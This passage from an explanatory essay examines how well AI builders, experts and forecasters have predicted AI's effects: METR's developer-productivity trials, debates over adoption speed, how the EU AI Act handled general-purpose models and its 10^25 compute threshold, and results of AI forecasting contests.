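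Programmers should be better able than carmakers to judge a tool's effect, because many of them use it every day. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers from large, well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

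Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each job, with equal odds. The 246 jobs took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available between February and June 2025.

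METR also described the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, and paid them more for closer predictions.

| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | −24% | 43 |
| Economics experts | −39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| No-change forecast | 0% | 19 |
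| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 39 |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** | |

The AI tools slowed the developers down, and the developers didn't notice. The machine-learning experts, who were the closest to builders of the tools, predicted the effect no better than the economists, and everyone did much worse than the no-change forecast. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they could tell long jobs from short ones. Their estimates of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

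The experts had reason to be optimistic, because earlier trials had found that AI made programmers 21% or even 56% faster, though on artificial exercises. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of the tools and already knew their code so well that AI could help little. The projects were large and complex, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and the output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up the output. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new or unfamiliar projects. The sample of 16 people is also small, but the range of uncertainty, from 2% to 39% slower, still excludes every group's forecast.

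METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. But the trial probably understates the gain, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants didn't submit jobs that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

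A reanalysis of the same data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a gain of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain.

Other measurements give much bigger numbers but are less reliable. From records of coding sessions in January 2026, METR estimated that seven of its technical staff finished the jobs they gave to AI between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats this as an upper limit on the benefit, since people give AI the jobs that suit it best and use it for some they would otherwise have skipped. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's employees, who knew about the first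 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Newer tools have probably turned the slowdown into a speed-up, but nobody has measured its size well, and all these figures predate the tools of late 2026. If the 18% figure for returning developers is roughly right or too low, their forecast of 24% was badly wrong for early 2025 but fairly close a year later. Simon and Newell made the same kind of error about chess, though their prediction took far longer to come true.

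### Invention, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a general reason to distrust builders' predictions about adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into the invention of a method, its development into products, and the diffusion of those products into people's lives and work. For example, a large language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. During diffusion, individuals must first learn to use the product, and then organisations and laws must adapt to it.

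Each stage moves at its own pace. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital may need years to change who signs off a diagnosis, and American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep growing fast. If they are right, someone who trains models has no special authority on adoption, and a hospital manager may know more about it.

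*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that popular measures of adoption are misleading. It reports that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. In a 2024 survey, most American doctors reported using AI, but only 12% had asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

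Their account fits radiology well. It fits driverless cars less well, because Waymo's trouble on freeways comes from the technology's limits, and the service has spread quickly in cities where the cars can handle the driving. Programming is even harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Developers turned down paid work rather than give up tools that hardly any of them had used a year earlier, and by February 2026 one such tool, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected. Revenue is better evidence of adoption than a count of users, because people who only try a product seldom keep paying for it.

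Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company may pay for software its staff ignore, and that programmers adopt new software more easily than hospitals do. Fast adoption also doesn't make the builders reliable forecasters, because METR's machine-learning experts misjudged the tools' effect on work even while programmers were adopting them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is hard to prove wrong. They describe its core as almost a tautology, and when asked what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would be much like 2025. A forecast of working hours would be easier to check. Narayanan's slides give an estimate, from before coding agents became common, that 40% of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

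## The European AI Act, drafted before general-purpose models were in wide use

Lawmakers rarely publish forecasts with dates and probabilities, but their laws often imply predictions about technology. A government that regulates delivery drones by weight, for example, assumes that heavy drones will remain more dangerous than light ones. If companies start flying small drones in swarms, that assumption fails and the law targets the wrong drones.

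The original 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act assumed that every AI system would have a purpose its maker knew in advance. The final version, agreed in 2023, assumed that the amount of computation used to train a model would be a good guide to what it could do.

### Sorting AI by its intended use

The European Commission, the executive body that writes the first draft of EU laws, published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These were either safety components in products such as lifts or systems whose intended purpose was dangerous enough and fell in one of several listed areas, which included hiring, education, credit and border control. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why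 Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) contrasts a program that screens job applicants, which would face strict duties, with a spam filter, which would not.

This suited most of the AI then on sale. A company that sells software for reading X-rays chose the training images, tested the software on X-rays and knows that hospitals will use it, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for the results.

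The scheme fits a general-purpose model badly. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a campaign group, points out that a system that identifies both skin cancer and potholes has two quite different purposes. A language model has far more. If a small firm pays for access to such a model and builds a hiring tool on it, the duties fall on the firm because its purpose is high-risk. But only the developer, which never intended the model for hiring, can inspect the training data or retrain the model.

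The Commission expected AI to change, so it gave itself the power to update the list of techniques that counted as AI and to add new high-risk uses. However, according to *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), a new use had to fall within one of eight listed areas and be at least as risky as the uses already included. The Commission could therefore easily update the techniques and uses, but it could not easily change the assumption that every system has a particular use.

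### How the rules changed before the Act became law

The Council, which represents the national governments, and the elected Parliament then amended the draft. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* records most of the steps.

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's draft | Not mentioned |
| 29 November 2021 | First Council text, under Slovenia | Exempt |
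| 13 May 2022 | Council text under France | Developers have some of the high-risk duties |
| September 2022 | Council text under the Czech Republic | Developers have duties, but the Commission will settle the details later |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | Same as in September |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Detailed duties for developers |
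| December 2023 | The institutions reach a deal | Duties for all developers, with more for models trained with over 10^25 operations |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not by itself trigger any requirement. The Council's *Progress report* (2021) explained that a developer might have little influence over whether another company's product complied with the law. Anyone who gave the system a purpose and sold it for that purpose would take on the duties instead. Uuk treats the Slovenian presidency's text as the first sign that the Council had seen the gap. That reading is generous, because the text turned an oversight into an explicit exemption. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that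 the text put all the liability on small firms that probably couldn't see inside the model or fix it.

France proposed duties for developers six months before ChatGPT came out, and the Council's position in December, just after the release, matched the text from September. These dates support Uuk, who disputes the popular account that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise and made their draft obsolete.

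ChatGPT seems to have affected how far the rules went. The Council had left the substance of the duties for the Commission to decide later. In Parliament, the two lead committees' draft report of 2022 contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, but a year later Parliament voted for a detailed set of duties. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Developers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangers, secure them against attack and report serious incidents.

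### What the drafters could have known

By April 2021 there was already a good deal of public evidence that one model could serve many purposes:

- In January 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved steadily and predictably as developers used more computation, data and parameters (the numerical weights that a model learns).
- In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task.
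- In June 2020 OpenAI began offering other companies access to its models. It contrasted this service with AI built for one use, and told customers they could try it on "virtually any English language task".
- Later that year the health company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical adviser, and other researchers showed that people could extract private training data from language models.

Neither the Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI nor its 2021 draft of the Act mentioned general-purpose models. The policy paper came out before GPT-3, but the draft was published ten months after OpenAI had put such models on sale.

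None of this showed that a chatbot would soon have hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and many impressive demonstrations never become popular products. But the drafters could have found the gap without forecasting adoption, by asking who would be responsible if another company built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, which was already possible.

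The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August, less than four months after the draft was published. Uuk, who works at the institute, says that it and others warned in that month's consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. According to a reading note on the paper, one of its examples was that GPT-3 often linked Muslims with violence in the sentences it wrote.

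Clarke and colleagues, academics at Cambridge and Valencia, replied to the consultation on 10 August. They named GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned several games, and expected such systems to become more important in the industry. They warned that it was unclear whether the developer or the firm adapting the model would have to meet the requirements, and urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market. The institutions argued over this question for the next two years.

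This was a good forecast, though it had no date or probability. It was also harder to pick out in 2021 than it is now, because Clarke and colleagues made more than a dozen recommendations and an official couldn't have known which would matter most. The people who pointed out the gap were policy staff and domain experts, not builders.

### What the companies argued

Industry groups noticed the same problem in the same month but drew the opposite conclusion. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, argued that a provider can't reasonably foresee every use of its system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) wanted the duties to fall on whoever turned a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system. In October, ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) added that companies offering general-purpose AI often have neither the knowledge nor the means to comply. According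 to the New Statesman, Google proposed a separate legal category for businesses that deploy such systems, and was willing to give them information but wanted no further obligations.

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote in a paper for EU officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). It accepted, however, that people could use the model in high-risk ways. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that OpenAI later replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the law had changed a great deal since. Also in September 2022, software associations argued in a letter published by BSA that covering general-purpose AI would mean regulating a whole technology instead of its risky uses. The American government also objected, calling the proposed duties burdensome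 and in some cases impossible to meet.

The companies were right that a developer can't foresee every use of its model. But that doesn't justify exempting developers from all duties, because they can still test a model for common faults and tell their customers what they find. The final Act requires developers to share information with firms that build on their models, and leaves those firms responsible for what they build.

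These letters are weak evidence of how well builders forecast. They were part of a dispute over who should pay for compliance, and many of the writers were lobbyists or lawyers, whose views may differ from those of the engineers who trained the models. Builders also disagreed with one another. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which share models openly, joined a letter in 2023 that accepted the need for careful scrutiny of general-purpose AI but asked for an exemption for open, non-commercial work. Still, none of the industry submissions from 2021 asked the Commission to close the gap by regulating developers.

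Critics of the companies could misjudge the politics too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* concluded in February 2023 that the companies' lobbying had achieved its aims, because both institutions had put off regulating general-purpose AI, but Parliament voted to regulate it four months later.

### Training computation as a forecast of capability

The negotiators needed a way to decide which models should bring extra duties for their developers. Under the final Act, a model may pose systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

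A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The table applies the rule to the developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Multiple of the threshold |
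|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 |

Computation has practical advantages as a test, since developers can estimate it before training starts and officials can apply the same number to everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests should not replace computation as the main threshold because they can't cover every possible danger. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), by contrast, calls thresholds such as 10^25 arbitrary and unscientific. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators have to rely on the companies' own figures.

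A fixed threshold implies a forecast that a given capability will always take about the same amount of training computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this is unlikely to hold, because better data and designs let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 10^24 by 2026.

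Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by using more computation when people use it. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 5% of its attempts, and a separate program can check each answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Models that reason at length before answering also rely on extra computation during use.

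*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations ignores the computation a model uses after training. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The first model would be at ten times the threshold and the second at a tenth of it. These figures are illustrations, not measurements.

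In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training its V3 model to reason at length. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on tests of mathematics and programming. Training V3 had used about a third of the law's 10^25 threshold, so the extra training would have needed twice as much computation as V3 to take R1 over it. DeepSeek's published costs suggest that it used far less. By this estimate, the law did not presume that R1 had high-impact capabilities, even though it was close to the best model available. This is only one example, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, and R1 benefited from V3's efficient design as well as from longer reasoning.

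The threshold can also cover too many models. The law is meant to pick out the most advanced ones, but as developers spend more on training, models well behind the leaders will also cross 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would exclude more of these models but also miss more models like R1. The threshold therefore works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger, and the Commission can partly correct for misses by designating a model below it, using criteria such as the model's number of business users.

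### The delays of 2025 and 2026

Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. By then more than twenty companies had signed a voluntary code that helps them show compliance. Euronews (2025) reported that Google had signed despite its concern that the rules could slow European AI, and that Meta had refused.

The rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission had drafted first, were slower to take effect. They were due to apply to systems such as hiring software in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would need were not ready, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. In May 2026 negotiators agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products,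 as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports. They also agreed to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The lawmakers also misjudged how long European institutions would take to write standards, an error that had little to do with AI. They should have known this subject better than any engineer. The companies that promised driverless cars had likewise been wrong about their own field.

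The delay may have lasting effects, because the high-risk rules mostly don't apply to systems already on the market. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) also criticises the amendments, but argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

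### Collingridge's dilemma and laws that are easy to amend

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called **Collingridge's dilemma**. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

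In 2021 few people used general-purpose models, and the Council could exempt them from the Act without much public attention. After ChatGPT made the models familiar, companies had more to lose from regulation, but the rules became stricter because politicians cared more. Companies' resistance may still grow. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The analysis doesn't show that these meetings caused the delays to the Act.

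Collingridge thought the answer was to make decisions that people could easily reverse once they discovered a mistake, rather than to forecast better. Clarke and colleagues applied a similar idea to the AI Act in 2021, asking for fixed dates on which the Commission would consider revising the rules. They doubted that a power to revise would be enough alone, because the bodies that control arms exports had struggled to keep their lists up to date.

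The final Act is easier to update than the draft. The Commission can change the computation threshold without passing a new law, and the code of practice can change without an amendment to the Act. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to new risks. Uuk sees this flexibility as the main achievement of the negotiations, though he helped shape these provisions and so is not neutral.

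Regular revision makes prediction easier, because officials who review a rule every two years need to look only two years ahead. Fye and colleagues found that shorter-term technology forecasts were more accurate. But someone still has to predict which parts of the law will need to change, and the 2021 draft allowed for updates to the wrong parts. Frequent revision also makes it harder for companies to plan and gives lobbyists more chances to weaken a rule. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) raise doubts about the Act's democratic legitimacy as well as its ability to keep up. These doubts matter more if officials can make large changes without a vote in Parliament.

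Flexible rules are still the better choice for a technology that changes this fast, provided that officials use their powers and have technical staff who can tell them when to act. As of September 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 floating-point operations and did not count computation during use.

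## Forecasting contests on AI progress since 2021

The drafters of the AI Act gave no probabilities that could be scored, and Sarma and colleagues point out that few forecasts of advanced AI have resolved. Three contests held since 2021 are an exception, because their organisers asked for numerical forecasts about AI one to four years ahead and many of the deadlines have passed.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

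In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks. They included MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score, and 60 to 70 of them shared $5,000 per benchmark.

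| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. On MATH the forecasters were partly unlucky, because Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

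Timing doesn't explain the errors in the longer forecasts, though. Steinhardt paid a separate group with a good record to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and they gave about a 75% chance that it would still be below 50%. Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% for 2025. That year, a leading model scored 97% on a sample of 500 of the problems.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this as an established result, but Steinhardt had no written forecasts from researchers. He based his suspicion on hallway conversations and on his own surprise at how much progress Hypermind's forecasters expected.

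He therefore put his own forecasts for June 2023 on record in July 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared them with Hypermind's and with those of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his middle estimate for that test, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above his middle estimate for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far off on MMLU for the second year running. In July 2022 their middle estimate for MMLU had been 72.5%, and Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

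The researcher did well once he wrote down numerical forecasts, while the paid generalists repeated one of their mistakes. Two forecasts by one volunteer are a tiny sample, but his expertise helped him list the improvements that could raise the MATH score, such as larger models and better step-by-step working, and estimate how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, although he forgot that larger models usually train on more data.

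Some insiders had a bigger advantage. One of Hypermind's forecasters commented under Steinhardt's post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. A builder with that kind of information can beat everyone else without having better judgement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity compared experts and generalists on a larger scale. Between June and October, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the experts typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, so builders and policy staff were in the same group. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters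 and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

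| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. How much more depends on the scoring rule. On the olympiad question, for example, AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the outcome is 1. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. A common alternative is the **logarithmic score**, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better.

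| Rule | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap | A forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 | 1.32 | 0.69 |

The superforecasters gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' penalty is 14% larger than the experts' under the Brier score and 54% larger under the logarithmic score. The Brier gap is smaller because that score depends on each forecast's distance from 100%, and both forecasts were far from it. The difference between two logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the forecasts, and the experts' probability was almost four times the superforecasters'.

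For someone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event, the ratio often matters more, since a 9% chance may justify a precaution that a 2% chance doesn't. In an average over 38 questions, the olympiad alone would separate the groups by only 0.003 on the Brier score. But the logarithmic score has a serious drawback too. It gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so one careless answer can outweigh years of good forecasts.

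Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, after underestimating it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect progress, and the AI results alone would overstate their expertise.

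Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend. The two simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, but a no-change forecast would have failed on all four AI outcomes. The overall scores therefore measure something quite different from the ability to foresee fast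 technical change, so the groups' equal result doesn't mean they are equally good at foreseeing it.

The correlations between participants' accuracy over three years and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose views on human extinction to trust, which the organisers had also hoped to learn.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the results.

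| Question | Starting figure shown | Median forecast | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
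| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents forecast AI capability well. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and their largest error was 20 points on Cybench, a hacking test. Some had expected AI companies to withhold high scores on that test, so part of the error came from misjudging the companies' behaviour rather than the technology.

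Forecasts of adoption and politics were much worse. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, whereas carmakers had been too optimistic about driverless taxis. The forecast of public concern was more than three times the actual figure, and predicting no change would have been several times closer.

Survey respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the conditions for all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, because of the weapons question. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help a beginner make such a weapon.

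The respondents selected themselves, so the survey is limited evidence about any wider group. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views are likely to predict fast progress, which is what happened in 2025. However, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were very slightly less accurate than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

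### Why forecasters misjudged the pace

One common mistake is to treat steady progress on a logarithmic scale as slow or slowing. Suppose that an AI system's odds of solving a problem, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, quadruple every year. If it starts with a score of 2%, its later scores are:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
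| Gain in points | | 6 | 17 | 32 | 27 | 11 | 4 |

Although the rate of improvement never changes, a forecaster in year 1 who extends the gain of six points a year will predict 26% for year 4, when the true figure is 84%. A forecaster in year 5 who sees the gains shrink from 32 points to 27 to 11 may conclude that progress is stalling, even though the system's failure rate is still falling by roughly three-quarters each year.

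The same mistake occurs with cost. A language model's error in predicting text falls by roughly the same percentage each time its developer multiplies the training computation by ten. If developers multiply their computation by the same factor every year, these improvements arrive at equal intervals, much as cost reductions do under Wright's law. An observer may still call this diminishing returns because each improvement costs ten times as much as the last. The rising cost does matter for the future, since developers can't multiply their spending forever.

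*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how people misjudged progress on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The best general-purpose models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, so many people expected meaningful progress to take years. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December. Extrapolating a steady trend would not have predicted this jump, but the low scores were weak evidence that the puzzles would stay hard.

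Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Some of AI Digest's respondents argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach the maximum, and the median forecast was seven points too high. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* was also too high, at 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. A logarithmic scale helps forecasters read a trend, but they still have to estimate its rate, which can differ widely between benchmarks. Over the survey year, the odds of success rose about eightfold on OSWorld but only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, where the starting score was o3's 72%.

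Another mistake is to start from an outdated score. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva had reached 50% around the time they answered, and most seem to have missed it. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better in that round simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

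Outdated figures also affected the revenue forecast in AI Digest's survey. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may explain about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it rose almost fivefold.

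Forecasters may also take their base rates from fields that change more slowly. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the usual winning method as taking a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present. This works well for elections and wars. In the 2022 tournament, it would have favoured predictions of small changes in every field, which suits carbon capture but not AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended. Alexander gives this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI.

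Some experts told Alexander that none of this proves the method wrong. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so one period of unexpectedly fast progress can make dozens of forecasts fail at once, and this will occasionally happen even to a well-calibrated forecaster. Evidence from before 2021 gives these experts some support. A review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. But forecasters have now underestimated progress for about five years, through several changes in how developers build models, so a single run of bad luck is becoming an unlikely explanation. This is a reason for forecasters to give measured trends more weight in AI than in most other fields.

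### AI systems as forecasters

Developers now enter AI systems in forecasting contests, and people have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting too. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models scored better than the site's human crowd but significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

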